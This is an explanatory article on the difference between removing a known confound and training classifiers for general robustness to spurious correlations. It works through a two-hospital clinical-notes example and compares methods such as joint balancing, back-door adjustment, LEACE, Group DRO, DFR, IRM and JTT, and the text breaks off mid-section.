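# Removing a known confound versus training for general robustness to spurious correlations

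## What a confound is, and how the two aims differ

A classifier is a program that learns from labelled examples how to label new ones. It picks up whatever patterns in the examples predict the label, and some of those patterns exist only because of how somebody gathered the data. For example, a model that reads chest X-rays can learn to recognise which hospital took the picture, and one that sorts photographs of birds can learn to look at the water behind them. These patterns help on the training data and on test data from the same source, but mislead the model when people use it elsewhere.

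Researchers respond in two broad ways. Deconfounding means naming the troublesome attribute (the confound) and training or editing the model so that this attribute stops influencing its predictions. General robustness training tries to keep a model from relying on unwanted patterns, without requiring its predictions to be independent of any named attribute. Papers often describe both in the same words and test both on the same data, but their aims differ, as a small worked example shows.

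### Two hospitals

Suppose a team wants to detect a medical condition from the text of clinical notes, X. The label Y is 1 if the patient has the condition and 0 if not, and Z is the hospital the note came from. Hospitals A and B supply 1,000 notes each, and 80% of the notes from A are positive, compared with 20% from B. The text contains evidence about the condition, such as symptoms and test results, which points to the right label 75% of the time at either hospital and for either label. Each hospital also has its own templates and abbreviations, so a model can always identify the hospital from the text.

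Hospital A has 800 positive notes and 200 negative ones. The evidence points to "no condition" in a quarter of the positive notes (200) and three quarters of the negative ones (150). Of these 350 notes, 200 are positive, so the best guess for a note from A is "positive" even when the evidence points to "no condition". By symmetry, the best guess for every note from B is "negative". The most accurate classifier on this training data therefore uses only the hospital and not the medical evidence.

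Logarithms give the same answer. Coming from hospital A adds ln(0.8/0.2) = ln 4 ≈ 1.39 to the log-odds that a note is positive, while the evidence adds or subtracts ln(0.75/0.25) = ln 3 ≈ 1.10. Since ln 4 exceeds ln 3, the evidence can never reverse the prediction based on the hospital.

| Classifier | Training data (A 80%, B 20%) | Balanced data (A 50%, B 50%) | Swapped prevalences (A 20%, B 80%) |
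|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the hospital only | 80% | 50% | 20% |
| Follows the evidence only | 75% | 75% | 75% |

Ordinary training, or empirical risk minimisation (ERM), minimises average loss on the training data without correcting for how those data came about. Here it favours a model that relies on the hospital, because doing so adds five points of accuracy. That model would also score higher on a held-out test set from the same 2,000 notes.

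The damage becomes visible if the team splits the notes by both label and hospital. *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (Ye, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) defines each such combination, written here as (y, z), as a group, and contrasts the average loss, which ERM minimises, with the loss in the worst group. In the example's four groups, the hospital rule is right on every positive note from A and every negative note from B, and wrong on all the others. Its worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the group where it does worst, is therefore 0%. The evidence rule is 75% accurate in all four groups. Overall accuracy is an average of the group accuracies, weighted by group size, so it can't fall below worst-group accuracy for any mixture of the four groups, as long as the kind of notes within each group stays the same.

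### Confounding shift and the shift ratio

The columns of the table differ in how often the label occurs at each hospital. Landeiro and Culotta (2018), in *Robust Text Classification under Confounding Shift*, named this kind of change confounding shift, which occurs when P(Y|Z) differs between training and use. Their example is a classifier that predicts from tweets whether someone smokes. In the training sample, 90% of the women and 50% of the men smoke, so words that women use more often get positive weights. If only 10% of the women among the new users smoke, those weights produce false positives. Landeiro and Culotta expect such shifts in practice because labelled training sets are small, so they can contain chance associations, and because the relation between an attribute and a label often changes over time.

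Other changes in the data don't always lower the hospital rule's accuracy. If A sends three times as many notes as B but the prevalences stay at 80% and 20%, the rule still scores 80%, because it scores 80% at each hospital. *Enhancing Robustness of Foundation Model Representations under Provenance-related Distribution Shifts* (Ding, Sheng and colleagues, 2023) isolates the harmful change by varying only P(Y|Z) between training and test, while holding constant the overall share of positives and the share of notes from each source. The table above also holds both shares constant, with half the notes positive and half from A in every column.

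The shift ratio measures how strongly label and confound go together:

α = P(Y=1 | Z=1) / P(Y=1 | Z=0).

With Z = 1 for hospital A, α is 0.8/0.2 = 4 in training, 1 in the balanced data and 0.25 after the swap. A value of 1 means no association. The ratio comes from *Backdoor Adjustment of Confounding by Provenance for Robust Text Classification* (Ding, Sheng and colleagues, 2023), which reports training at α = 0.2/0.5 = 0.4 on notes from two sources. Either source could be labeled Z = 1, so 4 and 0.25 describe equally strong associations in opposite directions. *DeconDTN-Toolkit* (Tan, Sheng and colleagues, 2026), which presents a software library for experiments of this kind, therefore uses log α, which is zero at balance, and measures the size of the shift as the difference between log α in training and in test. The example's α of 4 is realistic for such experiments, since *When Prompts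 Interact* (Sheng, Tan and colleagues, 2026) reports training at 0.2 and at 5.

The ratio applies directly only when label and confound each take two values. It also compares prevalences, whereas the classifier uses odds. In the example, the ratio and the odds of a positive note at the first hospital both equal 4, because 80% and 20% add up to 100%. Even with the same α, a model can have more reason to rely on the confound in one experiment than in another. Prevalences of 40% and 10% also give α = 4, but the odds of a positive note are then only 6 times higher at the first hospital than at the second, compared with 16 times in the example.

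### The same trap in real X-rays

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, studied a real version of the two hospitals. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and in 1.2% of those from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which makes α about 28. They measured AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, where 0.5 is chance. Ranking the pooled X-rays by hospital alone gave an AUC of 0.861. A neural network trained on both sources reached 0.931 on the pooled test set, but only 0.805 on the Mount Sinai images and 0.733 on the NIH images when each set was tested separately, because knowing the hospital doesn't help rank X-rays that all come from the same one.

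The network could also easily detect where an image came from. A separate model identified the source of more than 99.9% of the images from these two institutions. The metal markers that technicians place in the corner of the frame were an especially strong clue, but most regions of the image were enough on their own.

Zech and colleagues then deliberately changed the prevalences. They drew training sets of 20,000 patients, half from Mount Sinai and half from the NIH, with 5% pneumonia overall. When both sources had 5%, the model scored 0.739 on new pooled data and 0.732 on images from a third source, in Indiana. When Mount Sinai had 9.9% and the NIH 0.1%, the pooled score rose to 0.899 and the Indiana score fell to 0.641. The rise is better supported than the fall, because Indiana contributed only 39 pneumonia cases and the uncertainty ranges around its two scores overlap. Still, a gain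 of 0.16 on pooled data with no gain at a new site is what one would expect from a model that had learned to recognize the hospital and use it to predict pneumonia.

### A confound depends on where the model will be used

We can't tell from the training data alone whether the hospital is a confound. Rao, Monteiro and Mourao-Miranda (2017), in *Predictive modelling using neuroimaging data in the presence of confounds*, define a confound as a variable that affects the input (brain images, in their case) and whose association with the target in the sample is unrepresentative of the "population-of-interest", the population to which people will apply the model. If the association is representative, the variable is not a confound, however much it affects the images.

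If hospital A is a specialist centre that really does see the condition in 80% of its patients, and the model will serve A and B for years under those conditions, then the hospital is useful information about a patient. A classifier that follows it will be right 80% of the time, and a team that forces its model to rely on the evidence alone loses five points of accuracy with no benefit. If A's figure is high because somebody went looking for positive cases, it will fall in ordinary use, and the hospital is a confound. The 2,000 training notes are identical in both cases, so they can't show which one is true.

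The second explanation is the common one. Ding and colleagues report drug abuse in 41.1% of clinical notes from the University of Washington and 19.8% of those from an intensive-care database, and they attribute the gap mainly to how annotators selected notes at the two sites. Rao and colleagues concentrate on the case in which confound and target are independent in the population of interest (α = 1), which has become a common benchmark condition. Anyone who adopts it assumes that the two will be independent in future data, and has to justify that assumption for each application.

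Their definition is stricter than everyday usage in requiring a confound to be related to the target. They point out that brain imaging researchers often use "confound" for any uninteresting variable that affects the images, such as age or the make of scanner, whether or not it is related to the target. A scanner that adds noise equally to patients and healthy controls makes prediction harder, but it doesn't give the model a false clue.

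### Spurious correlations without a common cause

A spurious correlation is any association between an input feature and the label that the analyst does not want the model to rely on, whether or not anyone has named the feature. Every confound in Rao and colleagues' sense produces at least one. The confound leaves traces in the input, such as the template at hospital A, and these traces correlate with the label in training because the confound does. That association will not hold when the model is used, so nobody should want the model to rely on it.

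Many spurious correlations don't come from confounding in the textbook sense, where Z is a common cause of X and Y. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey, separates spurious correlations that exist in the world from those that sampling creates. For example, waterbirds appear in front of water more often than landbirds do in the world, but a photographer's signature might appear only on the waterbird pictures in one collection because of how the pictures were selected. An attacker can also plant a correlation by adding a small coloured patch to training images and giving them all the same label.

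The feature can also be a consequence of the label. Doctors treat a collapsed lung with a chest tube, and Zech and colleagues warn that a model may learn to detect the tube. It would then miss the untreated patients in an emergency department, who are the ones doctors need it to find. This correlation can arise without a third variable, and it may hold at every hospital.

Labelling may also explain part of the gap in pneumonia rates between Mount Sinai and the NIH. Software labelled the scans from the radiologists' reports, and Zech and colleagues counted a Mount Sinai scan as positive even where the radiologist only raised pneumonia as a possibility. Whether this makes the hospital a cause of Y depends on whether Y stands for the disease or for the recorded label, which is what models train on.

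Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, uses a toy grammar to show that a feature can correlate with the label even if changing it would never change the label, and that a feature that does affect the label can show no correlation with it. Since nearly every word correlates with the label to some degree, identifying the dangerous correlations takes knowledge of the subject. *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (2022) adds that the label often does depend on features that researchers call spurious. For example, the word "no" in a clinical note can reverse a diagnosis, so a model must take it into account without treating its mere presence as a sign of health. Making predictions ignore the word would therefore be a mistake, whereas they can safely ignore a hospital's letterhead.

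A model does not necessarily use every correlation in the data. *UNMASK* (2026), a method for finding spurious features in text classifiers, formally distinguishes the set of attributes that correlate with the label from the subset that the trained model exploits. A spurious correlation that a model relies on is usually called a shortcut.

### Two questions

The aims of the two kinds of method can now be put as questions about a trained model. Deconfounding is after a "no" to *does the model still use Z?* General robustness training is after a "no" to *does the model fail anywhere because of a feature it should not use?*

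The question about Z concerns one attribute, and an experiment could in principle settle it. *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing* (Feder, Keith and colleagues, 2021) describes a case almost identical to the two hospitals and asks whether the classifier's prediction would change if the hospital were different but the patient's true condition were the same. This idea is formalized as counterfactual invariance. The question about failure is open-ended because it includes features that nobody has thought of. Worst-group accuracy, the usual proxy, covers only predefined groups.

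A model can pass either test and fail the other. A classifier that detects the chest tube, and whose predictions are completely independent of the hospital, does not use Z but fails in the emergency department. To see the reverse, change the prevalences in the example to 70% at A and 30% at B. The hospital now contributes ln(7/3) ≈ 0.85 to the log-odds, less than the evidence's 1.10, so a classifier that calculates the probabilities correctly gives the same yes-or-no answers as the evidence and scores 75% in every group. But it still uses the hospital, since it gives a note with positive evidence a probability of 87.5% at A and 56% at B. This difference doesn't matter to someone who needs only the yes-or-no answer, but ranking patients for treatment by these probabilities would put B's patients behind A's patients with the same evidence.

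Poor accuracy in some group is also weak evidence of a shortcut. A classifier that labels every note "positive" ignores the hospital and everything else, but its worst-group accuracy is 0%, the same as the hospital rule's. Joint balancing removes the association between label and confound from the training data. It and training aimed at the worst group can therefore look equally good or bad on one measure for different reasons.

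### How the literature uses the words

Readers can't assume that a paper makes these distinctions. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, examined 287 papers and found that only 12 (4%) used a causal definition of "spurious". In 44%, a correlation counted as spurious because it does not generalise to new data, and in 36% because it is irrelevant to the task. Other definitions were based on harm or on what a human would look at, and a paper could use more than one definition. Bell and Wang conclude that spuriousness usually reflects what the developer intended and is rarely a property of the data.

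The meaning of "confounder" has drifted just as far. In a study of COVID-19 detection, *Discovery of a Generalization Gap of Convolutional Neural Networks*, Ben Ahmed, Goldgof and colleagues (2021) apply "confounding feature" to anything that a person would clearly rule out. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, complain that research communities with the same goal use different vocabularies and mostly cite their own members. (Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to understand questions but was reading the questioner's face.) Many machine-learning papers would call the background in the bird photographs the confounder. On the causal reading in *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders*, however, the confounder is the bird's characteristics, which determine both where it lives and what kind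 of bird it is. The model should use those characteristics, so a method that removed their influence would ruin it.

"Deconfounding" has a second established meaning in epidemiology and the social sciences, where it means correcting an estimate of how much one thing causes another. *Text and Causal Inference* (2020), a review of how researchers use text for that purpose, uses the effect of smoking on life expectancy as its example. Such work succeeds if the estimated effect is accurate, whereas a classifier for clinical notes estimates no effect and succeeds if its predictions hold up when the prevalences change. Some methods are used for both purposes. Landeiro and Culotta built a text classifier around a standard adjustment formula from causal inference, but noted that their goal was "robust classification, not causal inference".

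## What each method is told and what it optimises

Papers that propose a new method often sort earlier ones by whether the developer already knows which attribute is spurious. Li, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Let Samples Speak*, classify methods that use labels of the attribute as addressing "known" spurious correlations, and methods that have to guess as addressing "unknown" ones. Kumar, Deshpande and Sharma (2023), in *Causal Effect Regularization*, make much the same distinction, and describe methods for the "known" case as training a classifier to be invariant to the attributes the developer specifies.

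Methods differ in which attribute labels they need and in what their training optimises. A method may need labels for the training data, for the validation data (held-out examples that a developer uses to choose settings), or not at all. Needing labels doesn't determine what a method optimises. For example, a team can record the hospital of every clinical note and then train for something other than independence from the hospital. Two of the most popular methods use attribute labels this way.

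| Method | Labels of Z for training | Labels of Z for tuning | What it optimises | Must predictions be independent of Z? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training (ERM) | None | None | Average loss | No |
| Joint balancing | All examples | Optional | Average loss on data where Y and Z are independent | No, though it can follow |
| Back-door adjustment | All examples | Optional | Average loss with Z as an extra input, which the model later averages out | No, though the averaging aims at it |
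| Linear erasure (INLP, LEACE) | All examples that fit the eraser | Optional | Removal of linear traces of Z from the model's internal representation | Yes, as far as a linear classifier can tell |
| Independence penalties, adversarial removal | All examples | Optional | Average loss plus a cost for dependence on Z | Yes |
| Group distributionally robust optimisation (Group DRO) | All examples | Usual | Loss in the worst group | No |
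| Deep feature reweighting (DFR) | A small balanced set | Usual | Average loss on that set, changing only the last layer | No |
| Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) | The environment of each example | Usual | Average loss, using features for which one classifier is best in every environment | No |
| Just Train Twice (JTT) | None | Needed | Average loss with extra weight on a first model's mistakes | No |
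| Learning from Failure (LfF) | None | Needed | Average loss with extra weight on what a deliberately biased model finds hard | No |
| Conditional value at risk (CVaR DRO) | None | Needed | Average loss on the hardest fraction of examples | No |

None of these methods needs to know, once the model is in use, which hospital a new note came from.

### Joint balancing

Joint balancing changes the data and leaves the training procedure alone. Schrouff, Bellot and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Graph When Balancing Data for Fairness or Robustness*, define it by the weight that each example receives:

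w(y, z) = P(Y=y) P(Z=z) / P(Y=y, Z=z).

The numerator is the share of the data that group (y, z) would have if the label and confound were independent, and the denominator is its actual share.

In the two-hospital example, half the notes are positive and half come from A, so the numerator is 0.25 for every group. The 800 positive notes from A are 40% of the data and get a weight of 0.25/0.4 = 0.625. The 200 negative notes from A are 10% and get 0.25/0.1 = 2.5. After weighting, each of the four groups counts as 500 notes. The hospital now adds ln(0.5/0.5) = 0 to the log-odds, while the evidence still adds or subtracts 1.10, so the most accurate classifier follows the evidence. Balancing only the labels or only the hospitals would have changed nothing, because both were already at 50%.

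A developer can apply the weights to the loss, resample the data in proportion to them, duplicate examples from the small groups, or discard examples from the large ones. Discarding examples is the simplest method but loses the most data. Here it leaves 200 notes per group, or 800 out of 2,000. Landeiro and Culotta warn that this problem gets worse as the association gets stronger and the number of confounds grows. Weighting the loss keeps every note, but Schrouff and colleagues caution that it may underperform in networks with more parameters than they need to fit the data. Once the loss on every training example is close to zero in such a network, multiplying it by 2.5 makes little difference.

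Schrouff and colleagues prove that two conditions are enough for balancing to work. Among notes with the same label, the medical evidence must not depend on the hospital. Among notes from the same hospital, the rest of the text must carry no information about the label or the medical evidence. If both conditions hold, the most accurate model on the balanced data is also the most accurate one for any other strength of association between label and hospital, provided the overall share of positives stays the same.

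They tested this on images of handwritten digits, where the task was to tell small digits from large ones and the confound set the colour of a strip of noise across the top. On test images with no association between label and confound, balancing raised worst-group accuracy from 0.38 to 0.84. They then violated the second condition by giving the strip one colour if the label, the confound or both equalled 1, and another colour otherwise. Balancing makes the four groups equally large, but two of the three groups with the first colour have label 1, while the only group with the second colour has label 0. So the colour still predicts the label, even though label and confound are now independent. On test images without this link, worst-group accuracy was 0.00.

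### Back-door adjustment

Back-door adjustment lets the model use the hospital openly during training and then averages it away. Landeiro and Culotta, in *Robust Text Classification in the Presence of Confounding Bias* (2016), predict with

p(y | x) = Σ_z p(y | x, z) p(z),

where p(z) is the share of training examples with each value of the confound. The developer fits a logistic regression to the text plus the recorded hospital. For a new note, the model computes one probability as if the note came from A and another as if it came from B, and averages them using p(z).

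Landeiro and Culotta use a linear model to show the reason for including Z. Suppose y = β₀ + β₁x + β₂z + ε, and z is related to x by z = δ₀ + δ₁x + τ. If the developer leaves z out, the weight on x becomes β₁ + β₂δ₁, where β₁ is x's own contribution and β₂δ₁ is the part of z's contribution that x picks up because the two are related. Including z removes the second term from the weight on x.

In the two-hospital example, positive evidence gives odds of 4 × 3 = 12 at A and 3/4 at B, or probabilities of 92% and 43%, which average 68%. Negative evidence gives probabilities of 57% and 8%, which average 32%. Every note therefore scores 68% or 32% depending only on its evidence, and the yes-or-no answers are right 75% of the time in all four groups. The probabilities are slightly too close to 50%, since the correct figures on balanced data would be 75% and 25%.

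This calculation assumes that the model has assigned the whole effect of the hospital to the recorded attribute. But the templates and abbreviations in the text also identify the hospital, so the model could assign the effect to those words instead, and averaging over z would not remove it. The L2 penalty, which grows with the sum of squared weights, favours features that can produce the same effect with smaller weights. Landeiro and Culotta record the hospital as a feature with the value v instead of 1. At v = 10, that feature has the same effect with a tenth of the weight, so the penalty is a hundredth as large.

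Suppose that 20 template words appear in every note from hospital A and in none from hospital B, and another 20 do the reverse. The L2 penalty is smallest when the hospital's effect is divided among the features in proportion to their squared values, so a recorded attribute with value v takes v²/(20 + v²) of the effect, which is 5% at v = 1 and 83% at v = 10. Landeiro and Culotta call what happens to the template words undertraining, meaning that a strongly predictive feature keeps the weights of weaker ones small. Undertraining is usually a problem, but they cause it deliberately here.

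The approach depends on accurate records of the confound. *Controlling for Unobserved Confounds in Classification Using Correlational Constraints* (Landeiro and Culotta, 2017), a later paper on confounds that a developer can only estimate, reports that errors in z make the standard adjustments ineffective. The approach also suits fixed text features better than networks that keep changing their features as they train. Tan and colleagues fine-tuned whole language models, so they left it out of their main comparison.

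### Linear erasure

A neural network turns each input into a list of numbers, called a representation, and its last layer is usually a linear classifier on that list. Erasure methods edit the list to remove the information about the confound.

Iterative nullspace projection (INLP) removes information about the source from a representation. As Tan and colleagues describe it, the developer trains a linear classifier to predict the source from the representation, then projects the representation onto the directions that the classifier does not use. The developer repeats both steps until linear classifiers can no longer predict the source.

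Suppose, for example, that a network represents each note by two numbers: e, which is +1 for positive evidence and −1 for negative, and s, which is +1 for hospital A and −1 for B. In the first round, a classifier can predict the hospital perfectly from s, and the projection deletes s, as intended. But 65% of the notes from A have positive evidence, compared with 35% of those from B, because more patients at A have the condition. The second classifier can therefore predict the hospital from e with 65% accuracy, so the second projection deletes the medical evidence too, leaving the representation empty. Tan and colleagues relay the general objection that, where label and source are correlated, a classifier for the source may rely on features of the label. In the example, training the hospital classifiers on jointly balanced notes avoids the problem, because e then has no association with the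 hospital and INLP stops after one round.

LEACE, short for least-squares concept erasure, makes the smallest possible edit instead. *MidSteer* (2026), a paper on steering generative models, states the problem compactly. Among all maps g that consist of a linear transformation plus a constant, choose the one that minimises E‖g(u) − u‖² subject to Cov(g(u), Z) = 0, where u is the representation. The solution, in the notation of *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026), is

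g(u) = u − Σ^{1/2} P Σ^{+1/2} (u − μ).

Read from the right, the formula subtracts the mean μ and rescales the representation so that the directions that vary are uncorrelated and each have variance 1. P then picks out the part that covaries with Z. The last step undoes the rescaling and subtracts that part from the original representation. When Z has two values, P covers at most one direction. Afterwards, both hospitals have the same average representation, and a linear classifier trained to predict the hospital does no better than one that ignores the representation (a property called linear guardedness).

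For the two-number representation, the formula gives g(e, s) = (e − 0.3s, 0), where 0.3 is the average value of e at A. Positive evidence becomes 0.7 at A and 1.3 at B, while negative evidence becomes −1.3 at A and −0.7 at B. A linear classifier with its cut-off at zero therefore follows the evidence and scores 75% in every group. LEACE preserves the evidence here, whereas INLP destroyed all the information in the representation.

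It has done so only for linear classifiers, though. The four values are all different, so a small neural network placed after the eraser could work out the hospital from them and go back to the 80% rule. Within each label, the edited value also still depends on the hospital in a way that a linear classifier can use. Among positive notes, its average is now 0.2 at A and 0.8 at B. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* distinguishes erasure over the whole dataset, which LEACE achieves, from a stricter constraint within each value of the task label. Fitting LEACE on jointly balanced notes would remove this within-label dependence, because the average of e is then zero at both hospitals and the eraser removes only s.

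Related methods change the constraint or the way of enforcing it. *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* (2026) sets several of them side by side. SPLINCE also preserves the covariance between the representation and the task label. R-LACE sets up a contest in which a linear predictor tries to recover the concept while a restricted linear edit tries to stop it. The original *LEACE* (2023) paper gives a variant, Oracle LEACE, for developers who know Z for every new input as well:

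g(u) = u − Σ_uZ Σ_ZZ⁺ (Z − E[Z]).

This equals, up to a constant, the residual from linearly regressing each number in the representation on Z. Clinical researchers call this operation confound regression.

### Group DRO

Group distributionally robust optimisation (Group DRO) uses the same labels as joint balancing but aims at the worst group. Sagawa, Koh and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, train a model to minimise the largest average loss in any of a set of predefined groups:

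min_θ max_g (1/n_g) Σ_{i in g} ℓ(x_i, y_i; θ),

where n_g is the number of training examples in group g. In practice the algorithm keeps a weight for every group. After each batch of examples it raises the weights of the groups with high loss, and then adjusts the model using the weighted loss.

In the two-hospital example, the evidence rule is wrong 25% of the time in every group, and no other rule has a lower worst-group error rate. Group DRO therefore selects the evidence rule and gives the same yes-or-no answers as joint balancing.

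That result depends on how the developer defines the groups. The objective in Tan and colleagues' toolkit takes the worst case over sources, without splitting each source by label. With only two groups, A and B, the hospital rule is wrong 20% of the time in each group and the evidence rule is wrong 25% of the time, so the worst case now favours the hospital rule. A developer who has recorded every hospital correctly and runs Group DRO on these groups can therefore get the same model that ordinary training would have produced.

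If a large network fits every training example, its loss is near zero in every group, so the maximum over groups is near zero too. Training then has almost nothing left to improve, even though the model may still fail on new examples from the small groups. Sagawa and colleagues found that Group DRO did fail this way, and that a stronger L2 penalty or early stopping fixed it, raising worst-group accuracy by 10 to 40 percentage points on one language task and two image tasks.

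Nothing in the objective refers to a dependence between predictions and Z. The hospital labels serve only to sort the notes into groups.

### Deep feature reweighting

Deep feature reweighting (DFR) is based on the observation that a network can learn the right features but weight them badly. Kirichenko (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, trains a network normally, then retrains only the last layer on a small dataset in which the spurious correlation does not hold. *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (2023) describes the second stage as logistic regression on the frozen features, using a small dataset with groups of equal size.

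For the representation (e, s), ordinary training gives the evidence e a weight of 1.10 and the hospital s a weight of 1.39. Retraining the last layer on, say, 50 notes from each group leaves the first weight near 1.10 and brings the second close to zero. The representation still contains s, but the last layer barely uses it. Linear erasure instead deletes s from the representation, so the last layer can use only what remains.

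Retraining the last layer on a balanced set is joint balancing applied to one layer, but it needs hospital labels for only 200 notes instead of 2,000. Papers treat joint balancing as a correction for a confound and last-layer retraining as robustness training mostly out of tradition.

Kirichenko's DFR can only reweight features that reach the network's last layer. *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations* (Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky, 2024) points out that networks sometimes discard key attributes before that layer, and improves worst-group accuracy on several standard benchmarks by retraining a classifier on features from all layers. Schrouff and colleagues observe that DFR succeeded only with models pretrained on large datasets. They suspect that poorer representations mix the wanted and unwanted features too thoroughly for a linear layer to separate them.

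### Invariant risk minimisation

Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) needs to know which environment each example came from, an environment being any batch of data collected under its own conditions. It looks for features whose relation to the label is the same everywhere. If Φ turns an input into features, w is a classifier on those features, and R_k is the average loss in environment k, the problem is

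min over Φ and w of Σ_k R_k(w∘Φ), such that w minimises R_k(w̄∘Φ) over all classifiers w̄, for every k.

The developer wants features for which a single classifier is optimal in every environment. This is hard to solve because each constraint contains its own optimisation problem. The practical version, IRMv1, fixes the classifier w and adds a penalty that grows when a small change to w would lower the loss in some environment.

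Using the two hospitals as environments fails in the example, although the choice seems natural and Tan and colleagues use sources this way. Positive evidence means a 92% chance of the condition at A and a 43% chance at B, so no single classifier on the evidence alone is best at both, and IRM rejects the evidence as a feature. IRM accepts the evidence and the hospital together, because a model given both can correctly predict 92% at A and 43% at B, but this is the same model that ordinary training finds.

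IRM helps if the relationship between the label and the confound differs across environments. Suppose the team has notes from two years, with prevalences of 80% at hospital A and 20% at hospital B in the first year, and 60% and 40% in the second. Positive evidence means a 75% chance of the condition in both years, while being at hospital A means an 80% chance in the first year and a 60% chance in the second. Only the evidence has a stable relationship to the condition, so IRM favours it over the hospital. The team needs to record the year of each note but not the hospital. Few datasets include two years that differ so conveniently, and Tan and colleagues note that the benefit of IRM depends on the sample size and on how common and how strong the spurious correlation is.

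### Methods that guess the groups

Just Train Twice (JTT) uses no attribute labels in training. Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021), in *Just Train Twice*, train a first model in the ordinary way for a limited number of steps, and collect the training examples that it gets wrong into an error set E. They then train a second model from scratch, counting each example in E λ times:

λ Σ_{(x,y) in E} ℓ(x, y; θ) + Σ_{(x,y) not in E} ℓ(x, y; θ).

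If the first model predicts the label from the hospital alone, E contains exactly the 200 negative notes from A and the 200 positive notes from B. With λ = 4, each of these groups counts as 800 notes, the same as each of the other two. JTT then reproduces joint balancing without anyone having to record which hospital each note came from.

However, the second model follows the evidence only for λ between 4/3 and 12. At λ = 20, the negative notes from A count as 4,000 against 800 positive ones, so the best guess for any note from A becomes "negative", the reverse of the original shortcut.

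JTT also relies on the first model's mistakes coming from the shortcut. At the milder prevalences of 70% and 30%, the most accurate model already gives the same yes-or-no answers as the evidence, so the error set holds the quarter of notes in each group whose evidence is misleading. At λ = 3, these notes count as much as all the others combined. The evidence then no longer helps predict the label, and the second model can learn only from the hospital, the shortcut JTT was meant to remove.

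JTT requires the developer to have attribute labels for validation. Liu and colleagues choose λ, the number of steps for the first model and the other settings by worst-group error on a small labelled validation set, and found those labels essential. Setting λ = 1 is the same as ordinary training, so a good enough validation set should keep JTT from doing worse than ordinary training. Averaged over four datasets, JTT closed 75% of the gap in worst-group accuracy between ordinary training and Group DRO.

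Learning from Failure (LfF), an earlier method with a similar idea, trains its two models side by side. The first uses a loss called generalised cross-entropy, (1 − p^q)/q, where p is the probability that the model gives to the correct label. The pull of each example on the model is p^q times what it would be under the usual cross-entropy loss, −ln p, so examples that the model already finds easy count for more and it settles into the easiest pattern. The second model weights every example by

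W = L_B / (L_B + L_D),

where L_B and L_D are the cross-entropy losses of the biased first model and the second model on that example. Suppose the second model is still undecided and gives every note 50%. A note to which the biased model gives 90% on the correct label gets a weight of 0.13, and one to which it gives 10% gets 0.77, almost six times as much. These weights change throughout training, whereas JTT fixes its error set once.

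Both methods assume that the unwanted pattern is the one a model learns first. Li and colleagues give a simple case where such an assumption does not hold. On the same images of coloured digits, a method that treats the simpler feature as spurious works when the task is to read the digit and fails when the task is to name the colour.

CVaR DRO doesn't use a first model. It minimises the average loss on a fixed fraction of the training examples, those with the highest current loss, which is meant to cover the worst group. The smallest groups in the two-hospital example are each 10% of the data, which suggests a fraction of 10%. But the hospital rule is wrong on 20% of all notes and the evidence rule on 25%, so under either rule the hardest 10% are all mistakes. If loss is measured by counting errors, the objective therefore has the same value for both rules. It doesn't separate notes misclassified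 because of a shortcut from notes whose evidence was misleading. Liu and colleagues found that JTT had substantially higher worst-group accuracy than CVaR DRO.

### The same labels, a different target

In the two-hospital example, joint balancing and Group DRO over the four groups both lead to the evidence rule. Requiring predictions to be independent of the hospital among notes with the same label, written f(X) ⊥ Z | Y, would also lead to it. The example can't distinguish these aims because the evidence is equally good at both hospitals.

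Now suppose Hospital A runs better tests than Hospital B. The evidence points to the right label 90% of the time at A and 60% of the time at B, whichever label is correct. The prevalences are still 80% and 20%, and the team has recorded the hospital of every note.

After joint balancing, all four groups count equally and the hospital no longer predicts the label by itself. The evidence raises or lowers the log-odds by ln 9 ≈ 2.20 at A and ln 1.5 ≈ 0.41 at B. The best classifier predicts the label that the evidence indicates at both hospitals, with 90% accuracy at A, 60% at B and 75% overall. It still uses the hospital to set the probability of a positive label, which is 90% at A and 60% at B when the evidence is positive, because it has learned how reliable each hospital's tests are.

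Worst-group training allows the same result. No classifier can exceed 60% accuracy in both groups at B, so 60% is the best possible worst-group accuracy, and following the evidence everywhere achieves it. The objective does not require 90% at A, since any accuracy of at least 60% there gives the same worst case, but it does not favour a lower accuracy either.

Requiring f(X) ⊥ Z | Y lowers accuracy at hospital A by 30 points without raising it at B. Let t be the share of positive notes that the classifier labels positive, and u the share of negative notes that it labels positive. Under this requirement, t and u must each be the same at both hospitals. At B, t − u can't exceed 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2, so it can't exceed 0.2 at A either. When half the notes are positive, accuracy equals 0.5 + (t − u)/2, which is then at most 60% at both hospitals. To comply, the model has to go against the evidence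 on a randomly chosen 37.5% of the notes from A, which reduces accuracy there from 90% to 0.9 × 0.625 + 0.1 × 0.375 = 60%.

Independence penalties push a model in that direction by adding a term to the loss that penalises this kind of dependence. Adversarial removal does so by training the representation to prevent a second network from identifying the hospital. The kind of independence a developer chooses also matters. On the balanced data, the classifier that follows the evidence labels half the notes at each hospital positive, so its answers are already independent of the hospital overall and depend on it only among notes with the same true label.

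All of these methods can be given the same information, the label and hospital of every training note. Li and colleagues' "known" category therefore includes methods that would leave hospital A at 90% and, if it were extended to the penalties, would also include methods that would force that figure down to 60%. Group DRO and DFR use the same labels as joint balancing, but their objectives are closer to that of JTT, which doesn't use hospital labels in training.

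A developer can also combine the aims. Park, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness*, add two terms to the worst-group loss:

L_total = L_worst group + λ_spur L_spur − λ_core L_core.

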